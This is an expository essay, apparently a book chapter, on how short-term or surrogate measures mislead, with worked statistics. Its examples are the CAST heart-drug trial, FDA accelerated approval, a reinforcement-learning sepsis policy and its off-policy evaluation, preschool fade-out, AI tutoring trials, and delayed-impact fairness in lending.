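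In 1989 the researchers stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count after an average of 10 months as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). The causes were:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
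| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not heart-related | 3 | 5 |

Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* reports an early finding that the drugs multiplied such deaths by 3.6, but the multiple was about 2.6 in the final counts. Trials that stop early for harm often overstate it somewhat, but an increase this large is very unlikely to be chance.

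Ordinary medical practice hadn't revealed the problem, partly because deaths after a heart attack are not surprising. At CAST's rates, a doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs for ten months would expect one or two deaths, compared with about one without the drugs. The doctor would also have no placebo group for comparison. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting and heart failure, were equally common in both CAST groups, so a doctor watching for them would have had no warning.

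An earlier trial had also missed the increase in deaths. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a trial record, describes a pilot study that began in 1982 and gave 500 patients one of four drugs or a placebo. The pilot was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected deaths. If the five groups were equal in size, CAST's death rates would have produced about eight deaths in a drug group and three or four in the placebo group, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

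Commercial interests may also have helped the drugs win acceptance. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the case involved massive bias from industry sponsorship.

CAST settled the question only for patients like those it enrolled. The flecainide review argues that doctors later applied the result to other heart conditions without direct evidence. Doctors still have to predict the late outcome in groups where it hasn't been measured.

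### Accelerated approval

Waiting to count deaths can also harm patients, because people with fatal diseases may die before a trial finishes. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval, which *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* describes as a response to patients' demands for more flexibility. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that the agency considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In cancer, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

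Accelerated approval has given some patients early access to very good drugs. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* mentions pembrolizumab, now a standard treatment for several cancers. But checking whether the drugs help patients has often been slow. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* reports that the FDA had converted 139 accelerated approvals, or 50%, to traditional ones by the end of 2021, after a median of 3.2 years. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn another 12%. About 38% were still waiting, including some recent approvals. Among approvals from 2002 to 2011 that ended in withdrawal, the median time to withdrawal was 9.7 years.

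Cancer drugs account for many of the failures. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) lists 66 cancer uses approved between 2009 and 2022, of which 15 were later withdrawn because the drug was no better than standard care. Some failures are unavoidable in a programme that accepts uncertainty to approve drugs sooner, and a withdrawal doesn't mean the drug harmed anyone. However, patients may have passed up a better treatment before the results were known.

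Many confirmatory trials use another surrogate as their main measure. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examines 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017. For 23, all the required trials used surrogates as their main measure, and only 13 had at least one trial whose main measure was a clinical outcome such as survival. The second surrogate can be better than the first, for example if it measures how long a cancer stays under control instead of whether it shrank. But a trial that measures only surrogates can't rule out the kind of failure CAST found.

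A late confirmatory trial may be a sign that a drug has little benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval* studied 102 accelerated cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted to full approval, and found that trials of the most beneficial drugs tended to finish soonest. One likely reason is that a large benefit takes fewer patients and less time to demonstrate. Companies also have less reason to hurry a trial that might end a drug's sales.

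The rules on confirmatory trials have become stricter. In 2014 the FDA advised that a confirmatory trial should be under way, or its design agreed, by the time of approval. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022 lets the agency require a trial to have started before approval, makes companies report progress every six months, and provides a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. But *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, published in 2026, finds that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs awaiting confirmation had passed their deadline, although some of those approvals probably predate the law.

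### A sepsis policy rewarded for survival

If medical records include the late outcome, a learning system can train on it instead of a surrogate. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Intensive care doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can harm a patient, and doctors disagree about the doses.

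The team used records of 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital, training on 80% of them and using the rest to choose between models. They took up to 72 hours of each record, around the start of sepsis, and divided it into four-hour steps. At each step, a clustering algorithm assigned the patient to one of 750 states based on 48 measurements, including vital signs and laboratory results. The 25 possible actions at each step combined five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.

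The system received a reward of +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, and −100 if not. All other rewards were zero. To connect this outcome with earlier doses, the team counted how often each action led from one state to another, and used these frequencies to calculate the value of every action in every state:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

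Here $T$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R$ is the reward on arrival, $V$ is the value of the new state if treatment continues under the same policy, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Suppose one dose leads to a state worth 70 with 90% probability and otherwise to a state worth −20. Its value is $0.99 \times (63 - 2) \approx 60$. A dose that leads to the better state only 70% of the time is worth about 43, so the policy recommends the first dose. The calculation works backwards from the final outcomes until every state has a value.

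The system was evaluated over 90 days but optimised at most 72 hours of decisions. Discounting has little effect over so few steps, and a death on day 80 counts the same as one on day 5 if the patients' records are equally long. What other doctors did after the 72 hours also affects the reward, but the method attributes that effect to the early doses.

On a separate set of 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units, the team estimated the doctors' policy at 56.9 and the learned policy at 84.5, on the scale from −100 to 100. The outcome here was death in hospital, because the records didn't include survival at 90 days. The learned policy would have given less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did, with patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

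### Judging a policy from other doctors' decisions

Nobody had treated a patient with this policy, so the 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from records of decisions made under another. The team used importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have recommended. The weight of a patient with $T$ decisions is

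$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a policy chooses the action the patient actually received. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

Suppose 4,000 patients each have ten treatment decisions, and doctors choose the new policy's recommended dose half the time. A patient's treatment matches the policy at all ten steps with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000, so about four patients match. If the new policy always chooses its recommended dose, every other patient has a weight of zero. With survival scored as 100 and death as −100, the estimate is 100 if all four matching patients survived, 50 if one died, and 0 if two died.

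Now suppose that the new policy is no better than the doctors, and that 20% of patients die under either. The doctors' value is then 60, and 4,000 outcomes are enough to estimate it accurately. There is a 41% chance ($0.8^4$) that all four matching patients survive, in which case the evaluation would give a perfect score to a policy that is no improvement.

Real data can be nearly as thin. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar sepsis policy on patients from the same Boston database. Komorowski and two of his co-authors also worked on this study. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight in the evaluation. These patients were unusual, because their records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common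 action matched only 167 patients.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to avoid zero weights by having their policy choose the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Every patient then counts toward the estimate, but other things being equal, a single treatment that differs from the recommended one makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller. The estimate therefore still depends mostly on patients whose treatment matched the recommendations.

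The size of the reported gain is also a reason for doubt. Gottesman and colleagues convert values into death rates with the approximation $V \approx \gamma^T(100 - 200m)$, where $m$ is the death rate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the 16.4% recorded. The learned policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. If the patients who counted most in the estimate had much shorter records, the implied death rate would be higher, perhaps 6%, but then the estimate would depend on unusual patients. Better dosing alone seems unlikely to prevent most sepsis deaths, since more than a decade of attempts at new treatments had failed to reduce them.

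### Criticisms and replies

In the main published critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found that a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored better than the doctors. The original team, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the evaluation of that policy keeps only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They added that their own policy can't benefit in the same way because it gives more vasopressor than the doctors did.

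The reply shows that the learned policy isn't just to do nothing, but not that the patients whose treatment matched it were typical in other ways. The evaluation had rated no treatment, an obviously dangerous policy, above real doctors. Gottesman and colleagues got the same result with one of their estimators and warned that such estimates are unreliable for sepsis.

They also noticed that learned policies often recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the algorithm learns that the usual treatment has a low value. A rare alternative may look better because the few patients who received it happened to survive. Komorowski and colleagues had excluded transitions seen fewer than five times, and reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This prevents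 the strangest advice, but five cases is still very few. If the true death rate is 20%, all five patients survive about a third of the time.

The 2018 paper's other main evidence was that patients who received doses close to the recommended ones had the lowest mortality. Gottesman and colleagues showed that this pattern can be misleading. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their learned policy, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three plots had the same pattern, largely because sicker patients receive higher doses. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge a different flaw in their own plot, which counts a litre too much fluid followed by a litre too little as a perfect match.

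Jeter and colleagues also wanted the system to learn from short-term goals such as blood pressure. The original team defended the late reward by pointing to trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had led to worse survival. The CAST results support this argument. But the late reward made the system harder to evaluate, because a single outcome at the end of a record gives much less information about each dose than a measurement every four hours. Survival was still the right outcome to measure, even though it is hard to learn from records how each dose affects it.

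Komorowski and colleagues agreed with their critics more than the dispute suggests. They called the system "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and said it needed prospective testing.

### Later outcomes don't remove confounding

Even with plenty of matching patients, confounding can mislead a system that learns from survival. Sicker patients receive different treatments and also die more often, so the system may credit a treatment for survival that is due to its usual recipients being healthier to begin with.

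In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) tested how much confounding matters, using data on 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry and a reward based mainly on disability after three months. A learned policy for preventing blood clots appeared to do better than the doctors, by 0.0101 on the reward scale in one version (p = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from their condition before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the prediction and the result. After Rhee corrected the reward for avoiding early deterioration in the same way, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

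The apparent gain also disappeared when disability was measured after a year, falling from 0.0133 before the correction to −0.0004 after it. Rhee estimates that the correction may remove up to about a quarter of any real treatment effect, so the study can't rule out a small benefit, and it covers strokes in only one country. But it gives a good reason to distrust similar claims about other diseases when they don't include such a check. In the sepsis case, the 48 measurements may also leave out things that a doctor saw at the bedside.

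### Learned treatment policies in 2025 and 2026

Sun and Tang (2025) note in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that nearly all later sepsis studies copied the 2018 design's four-hour steps. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and the one-hour and two-hour policies performed best overall in one of their two training set-ups. But shorter steps make importance sampling harder. In the example above, two-hour steps would mean 20 decisions per patient instead of 10. If the doctors' choices at each step were independent, fewer than one patient in a million would have treatment that matched the policy at every step.

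Researchers still publish treatment policies supported only by past patient records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a steroid-dosing policy on one American database and tested it on another. Testing on a second database shows that the results don't depend on one hospital's habits, but it doesn't remove the confounding that arises because doctors everywhere give sicker patients more treatment.

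Trials of early vasopressors provide some indirect evidence about the 2018 policy's main advice. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a review from September 2026, finds that starting vasopressors before patients have received all their fluids reduces early fluid use and brings blood pressure to its target sooner. Two large randomised trials found no improvement in survival, so a treatment can improve early measurements in sepsis without saving lives. The trials don't refute the policy, because it adjusts doses to each patient and the review suggests that a subgroup with very relaxed blood vessels may benefit.

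Other studies test how doctors respond to the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to measure how the 2018 system's suggestions affected prescriptions. Such experiments are quick because the outcome is the prescription itself, but they can't show whether patients would live longer.

A randomised trial could answer that question, but it would have to be large. If 22% of patients die under usual care and 20% die under the policy, a trial would need about 13,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

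## Education programmes whose effects fade or appear years later

A school programme can take decades to judge, because some of the outcomes governments hope for, such as steady work, come only in adulthood. Nearly all preschool programmes raise children's scores by the end of the preschool year. When researchers keep testing the same children, they usually find that the gain shrinks or disappears, a pattern known as fade-out. Sometimes a much later follow-up finds benefits in adulthood that the earlier tests did not predict, which is called a sleeper effect. The same programme can therefore look successful when the children are five, ineffective when they are eight and successful again when they are forty.

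### Perry Preschool and Head Start

In the 1960s, researchers at Perry Preschool in Ypsilanti, Michigan, divided 123 poor African American children, largely at random, into 58 who attended an intensive preschool and 65 who did not. At age five, the preschool group led by more than 10 IQ points, but by age eight the two groups were almost level. At 40, the preschool group had median earnings of about \$20,800 a year, compared with \$15,300 for the others, and 36% had been arrested five or more times, compared with 55%.

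*Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) traces most of the hopes for public preschool to two small, intensive projects, Perry and Abecedarian. Children who did not attend them had few stimulating alternatives. Larger programmes have had less consistent results.

Head Start is the US government's preschool programme for low-income families. The one randomised study of it with a longer follow-up covered nearly 5,000 children. Those who won a place gained more than the control group in literacy and language, but not in maths. This advantage had disappeared by the end of kindergarten. The study ended in third grade, when the children were about nine, too early to detect adult effects like Perry's.

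In 2009 the economist David Deming compared siblings born between 1976 and 1986, some of whom had attended Head Start. Those who attended scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on tests at five and six, but only about 0.05 higher by their early teens. As young adults, they did 0.23 standard deviations better on an index of outcomes such as finishing high school, being in good health, and being in work or education. Comparing siblings removes differences between families, but parents may have had reasons for sending one child and not another, which could bias the comparison.

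Pages and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2020 with more years of data on Deming's sample and found smaller adult benefits. Among children who attended Head Start more recently, the effects were mostly negative, and attendees were less likely to be in work or school than siblings who had not attended. Deming's result may have been right for Head Start in the early 1980s, but it may be a poor guide to the programme today. Nobody will know how today's four-year-olds fare as adults until the 2040s, and by then preschools and the alternatives to them will have changed again.

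### Smaller classes in Project STAR

Tennessee tested smaller classes on about 11,600 children from 1985 to 1989 in a trial called Project STAR. *The effect of smaller classes on infection-related school absence* describes how each school randomly assigned children and teachers to a small class of 13 to 17 pupils, a regular class of 22 to 26, or a regular class with an aide. Children who began kindergarten in a small class stayed in one through third grade. Those in small classes scored four or five percentile points higher, but their lead shrank once all the children were in regular classes in fourth grade.

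In 2011 a team led by the economist Raj Chetty linked the children to tax records up to age 27. Pupils from small classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be at college at 20, but the team couldn't detect a difference in earnings at 27.

Because children were randomly assigned to kindergarten classes, researchers could compare children at the same school whose classmates had done well or badly on tests at the end of the year. Being in a class that was one standard deviation better raised earnings at 27 by about 3%, even though the advantage in test scores had faded in later grades. Teachers still rated these children higher on effort, initiative and behaviour in fourth and eighth grade. The comparison can't separate the effect of a good teacher from that of good classmates, so a school can't use it to decide which to pay for.

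### Tennessee's pre-kindergarten trial

Assessments of Tennessee's Voluntary Pre-K programme have changed more than once. The programme offers a free year of preschool to four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites had more applicants than places, so researchers could allocate the places at random. Durkin and colleagues analyse 2,990 of the applicants, 1,852 who received an offer and 1,138 on the waiting list. According to Vanderbilt University's *The Power of Pre-K* (2016), Mark Lipsey and Dale Farran, who led the study, fully expected lasting benefits.

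The first results agreed with them. Brookings' *Expectations of sustained effects from scaled up pre-K* reports that at the end of the year the preschool children scored higher on all six tests, with the largest gains in literacy. Farran, Lipsey and Durkin (2021), in *Scaling up Pre-k Statewide*, put the overall gain at 0.32 standard deviations. By the end of kindergarten most of the effects were no longer statistically significant. Then the state's own exams showed the preschool children falling behind (in standard deviations):

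| Exam | Effect of receiving an offer | Effect of attending |
|---|---|---|
| Third grade, reading | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Third grade, maths | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Third grade, science | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| Sixth grade, English | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Sixth grade, maths | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Sixth grade, science | −0.13 | −0.25 |

The two columns differ because the lottery didn't fully control who attended. About 87% of children with an offer went, but so did 34% of those on the waiting list, who got places later. The offer changed attendance for only about half of the children, so the effect of attending is about twice the effect of an offer. An effect of −0.33 would move an average child from the 50th percentile in maths to about the 37th.

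By the end of sixth grade, children offered a place were also more likely to have a rule violation on their school record (23.1%, compared with 18.5% of the control group), and this gap had grown each year. In sixth grade, 11.7% of them were receiving special education, compared with 8.4% of the control group. The groups were equally likely to have repeated a year.

An evaluator who stopped at the end of preschool would have recommended expanding the programme. One who stopped a year later would have called it harmless but ineffective, and one who waited until sixth grade might have recommended closing it.

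Some of the change could come from differences in measurement, because the early gains come from 1,076 children whose parents agreed to individual testing, while the later figures come from state exams taken by nearly everyone. But the children in the smaller group kept taking the individual tests, and by third grade nearly all their results had turned slightly negative. They also did worse than their controls on the sixth-grade exams, by 0.11 standard deviations in maths.

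The same children have since gone through high school. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* lists graduation, college-entrance scores and disciplinary records among the data the team collected under a grant that ended in June 2025. Its results summary covers the pandemic's effects on schooling, so it is still unclear whether the lottery winners graduated more or less often than the losers.

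### Why effects fade, and why some return

The simplest explanation for fade-out is that the other children catch up. Preschools often teach skills that have a ceiling, such as knowing the 26 letters of the alphabet. Suppose children who went to preschool start kindergarten knowing 24 letters and the others know 12. A year later both groups know all 26, so the gap has closed even though nobody has forgotten anything. Vocabulary and mathematical reasoning have no such ceiling and matter more in later grades, but they are harder to teach and to test.

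The first results look so good because a test given at the end of preschool mostly covers letters and sounds, which the children have just been taught. In a 2020 review that Durkin and colleagues discuss, Bailey and colleagues conclude that a programme should aim at skills that teaching can change, that later learning depends on, and that children wouldn't pick up anyway. Letters don't meet the last condition, because children would learn them without the programme.

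A 2017 review by Bailey and colleagues describes two other ways an early gain might last. A programme may get a child past a critical point, for example by keeping them from repeating a year, after which they no longer need the original advantage. Or good schools may build on the gain. In Tennessee, the 12% of children who went on to better schools with better teachers did benefit in third grade, although this is a small group picked out after the fact.

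A test-score lead that disappeared at age eight can't explain sleeper effects in adulthood. The usual explanation is that programmes also improve self-control, effort or behaviour, which school tests don't measure but which matter to employers and courts. The teachers' ratings in Project STAR fit this, as do the results of a randomised trial. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* (Bierman, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2025) followed 356 children from Head Start classrooms, some of which had added lessons in social and emotional skills. In high school, pupils who had the lessons had fewer emotional symptoms, by 0.41 standard deviations, and fewer behaviour problems, by 0.27. The lessons had no direct effect on grades or on graduating on time.

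Other children catching up could explain why a programme's benefit shrinks to zero, but not why children who attended Tennessee's pre-K programme ended up behaving worse than those who didn't. Durkin and colleagues speculate that in a class of 20 four-year-olds, the adults have to impose so much control that children don't learn to control themselves. Poor early behaviour is not a reliable warning of worse long-term outcomes, though. Children in the Abecedarian programme were more aggressive in their first years of school and still did better as adults.

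### Doubts about the long follow-ups

The Perry study had only 58 children in one group and 65 in the other, so a difference between them has to reach about 0.35 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Smaller true effects would usually go undetected, and estimates of them that did reach significance would tend to be too large.

Long studies also measure many outcomes. If a programme had no effect on 20 independent outcomes, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. Michael Anderson corrected for this in a 2008 reanalysis of Perry, Abecedarian and a third project, and found significant long-term benefits for girls but not for boys. A 2010 reanalysis of Perry led by James Heckman, which also allowed for departures from random assignment, found lasting effects for both sexes. Tennessee's exam results are less likely to be chance findings,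 since the negative effects on all three sixth-grade scores had p-values of 0.002 or lower. Its special-education result is weaker, because it lost significance when the researchers filled in missing records with estimates.

The programmes that get a long follow-up may also be a biased sample. Funders have little reason to spend decades tracking children from a programme whose effects disappeared in the first year, so we don't know how many of those programmes had sleeper effects or turned harmful, as Tennessee's did.

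Comparison groups also differ between studies. Most of Perry's control children attended no preschool. One study of a lottery for places in Boston's public preschools found no effect on third-grade scores, but about 96% of the children who missed their first choice attended another preschool. A separate study of earlier Boston lotteries, mentioned in the Institute for Family Studies' *Pre-K Can Be Bad for Some Kids*, found no gain in test scores but higher college attendance, which gives some support for sleeper effects outside the famous small projects.

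### AI tutoring in Turkish high schools

With AI tutors, early and later measures can diverge within a single lesson. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two tutors with nearly 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat interface like ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual materials, such as the textbook. All the students then took an exam without AI.

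KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. Bastani and colleagues argue that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most GPT Base students just asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time.

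The 17% drop is less certain than it sounds because the researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups, so the trial has 44 independent units instead of nearly 1,000. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) recalculated the results in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, using methods suited to so few classes. They estimate that GPT Base lowered exam marks by 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 12.4 to a gain of 1.5. Six of the 13 GPT Base classes had teachers who taught no class in another group, which makes it hard to separate the tool's effect from the teacher's.

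The practice gains remained after the recalculation. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 36.1 points, but its effect on the exam was −0.4, with an interval from −4.2 to 3.3. The very large gain in practice therefore led to at most a small gain on the exam a few minutes later. Because the exam took place in the same session as the practice, the trial didn't measure what students remembered a month later. By then, the harm from GPT Base could have faded, and an effect of GPT Tutor could have appeared.

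### Skills after AI use

People do worse when they lose a useful tool, as an accountant would without a spreadsheet. To show that AI use has weakened a skill, researchers need to compare AI users with people who never had the AI, and test both groups without it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues distinguish between losing a tool and losing a skill, and several recent experiments were designed to account for this difference.

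*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading with 1,222 people. People who used AI did better while they had it, but once it was removed they performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, puts the loss at about 0.42 standard deviations, concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

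The same review describes a trial with the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised 211 students' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Students who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant write for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. This fits the Turkish trial, but the students chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more motivated to learn.

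Results on writing and programming are also mixed. The review covers a trial by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved 117 students' essays without any detectable gain in knowledge. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a study in which practice with AI improved people's later unaided writing. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which AI access left developers with a weaker understanding of an unfamiliar code library. The paper adds that such results don't by themselves show a lasting loss of skill.

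Some experiments have found no clear loss. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who had used a chatbot answered 62% of later questions correctly, against 65% for people who hadn't, a difference that was not significant. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI helped people finish a board game with 27 of the 64 discs instead of 22, but gave them no reliable advantage in later games without it. Players who did better with the AI tended to do worse alone, so a developer who judged the assistant by assisted scores would have rated it highest for the players who tended to learn least.

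People can also learn an AI system's mistakes. In a study by Vicente and colleagues that the October analysis re-examines, 86 medical students practised a simulated diagnosis task, some with an AI adviser that was reliable except on one type of difficult case. When they later worked alone, those who had used the adviser got 26% of those difficult cases wrong, compared with 1% in the control group. They did slightly better than the control group on the other cases. An average over all cases would partly hide the problem, and so would a test that left out the difficult ones.

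The evidence from medical practice is more limited. In an observational study of colonoscopy, doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of patients before AI assistance was introduced, and in about 22% when they worked without AI after becoming used to it. The drop may reflect a loss of skill, but doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods.

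Few studies last longer than a session. In one by Barcaui, cited in the review, students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers almost three years of use of a commercial maths platform after ChatGPT's release and finds that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. It covers real schoolwork but provides weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, because it relies on differences in how easily AI could solve each problem and whether anyone supervised the student.

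An AI tool's benefits can also fade. Corbett and Tangen had 375 people with firm misconceptions about psychology read a textbook passage, talk to an AI that challenged the misconception, or talk to an AI about something neutral. Right after the conversation, people whose AI had challenged them believed the misconception 36.6 points less, on a 100-point scale, than the neutral group. Two months later the difference was 20.8 points. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues calculate that about 62% of the shrinkage came from the neutral group, whose belief fell without any correction, and the rest from people returning to their old view. As with the alphabet, most of the fade-out came from the comparison group catching up, but the split is uncertain because more people had dropped out of the neutral group by then.

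It doesn't always matter if people get worse at doing something without a tool. Few people mind that they can no longer do long division quickly, because calculators are reliable and always available. But students need some skill of their own to notice when an assistant is wrong, and an assistant that was right 51% of the time needed a lot of checking.

### What a reward for immediate learning would select

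A developer might train an AI tutor on how well each student does during the session. In the Turkish trial, this reward would have ranked GPT Tutor first, GPT Base second and no AI last. On the exam a few minutes later, students who had practised without AI did as well as those who had used GPT Tutor and perhaps better than those who had used GPT Base. The reward would also push a tutor to give away more of the answer, since each extra hint raises the practice score.

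Rewarding an AI tutor for the student's gain on an unaided test at the end of the session removes its incentive to do the student's work, but still favours whatever improves fastest. Training would steer the tutor towards teaching letters before vocabulary and worked procedures before reasoning, and would encourage cramming. People who study something in one sitting often do better on an immediate test, but worse on a later one, than people who spread the same amount of study over several days. If an hour of cramming raises today's score by 20 points and next month's by 5, while an hour of spaced practice raises them by 12 and 10, a tutor rewarded only for today's score would favour cramming.

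A developer could easily fix this problem by testing students again a month later and training on that result. But neither that test nor a surrogate index fitted only to test scores would capture changes in effort or self-control. This omission can be large. Rewarding preschools for test scores at age eight would have given the Perry programme almost no reward, because its IQ gains had disappeared by then and the differences in earnings and arrests were still decades away.

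## Lending and fishing: decisions that change what happens next

Some decisions change the conditions for later ones. A bank that approves a loan affects the borrower's next application, and a fleet that catches more cod this year leaves fewer to breed. If a system is trained to optimise only the immediate result of each decision, its training does not account for these later effects.

### How a loan changes the next application

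Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that lends to two groups of people, one of which has lower credit scores on average. The score predicts each applicant's chance of repaying, and the bank lends to everyone above a threshold. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. If $\rho$ is the chance of repayment, the expected change in score is

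$$\Delta = c_+\,\rho + c_-\,(1-\rho)$$

where $c_+$ is the gain from repaying and $c_-$, a negative number, is the penalty for default. In the team's simulations repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150, so $\Delta = 75\rho - 150(1-\rho) = 225\rho - 150$. This is positive only when $\rho$ is above two thirds. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, and one with a 50% chance loses 37.5.

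If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, a loan is profitable only when the chance of repayment exceeds 80%. The bank will therefore refuse people whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%, although a loan would raise their scores on average.

In a made-up example, 100 people apply to the bank for loans. They fall into five groups of 20, with repayment chances of 90%, 75%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The bank lends to the safest group first, then to each riskier group in turn.

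| Share of the group given loans | Repayment chance of the last 20 | Average change for the last 20 | Average change for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +11.25 |
| 80% | 40% | −60 | −0.75 |

A bank that cares only about profit lends to 20% of the group. Lending to 40% is best for the group. Lending to 60% is still better for the group than lending to 20%, though the last 20 borrowers end up worse off. Lending to 80% leaves the group worse off than no loans at all.

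Liu and colleagues say a lending policy causes active harm if it lowers a group's average score, and relative harm if it leaves that average lower than a profit-maximising bank would. They prove that a profit-maximising bank never causes active harm if every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults and earns only interest otherwise.

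They then add two fairness rules. Demographic parity makes the bank lend to the same share of each group, and equal opportunity makes it lend to the same share of each group's members who would repay. Either rule can make the disadvantaged group's average score rise, stay the same or fall. Parity is most likely to do harm when the group is a small part of the bank's business. The bank earns most of its profit from the larger group, so it complies mainly by lending more to the smaller one. In the example, matching a lending rate of 80% would turn a gain of 10.5 points in the average score into a small loss. Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend too much, and for some groups with wide internal inequality it makes the bank lend less than it would without any rule.

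The team tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and simply maximizing profit did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that neither parity nor equal opportunity caused active harm.

### Criticism of the lending model

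The scores in that test are real, but the 75 and 150 points are assumptions. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) objects that the method needs to know exactly how a decision affects people later, which a bank usually doesn't. It proposes learning the effect from data instead, such as borrowers' savings or debts two years after the decision. The bank would have to collect those figures and wait two years for the first ones.

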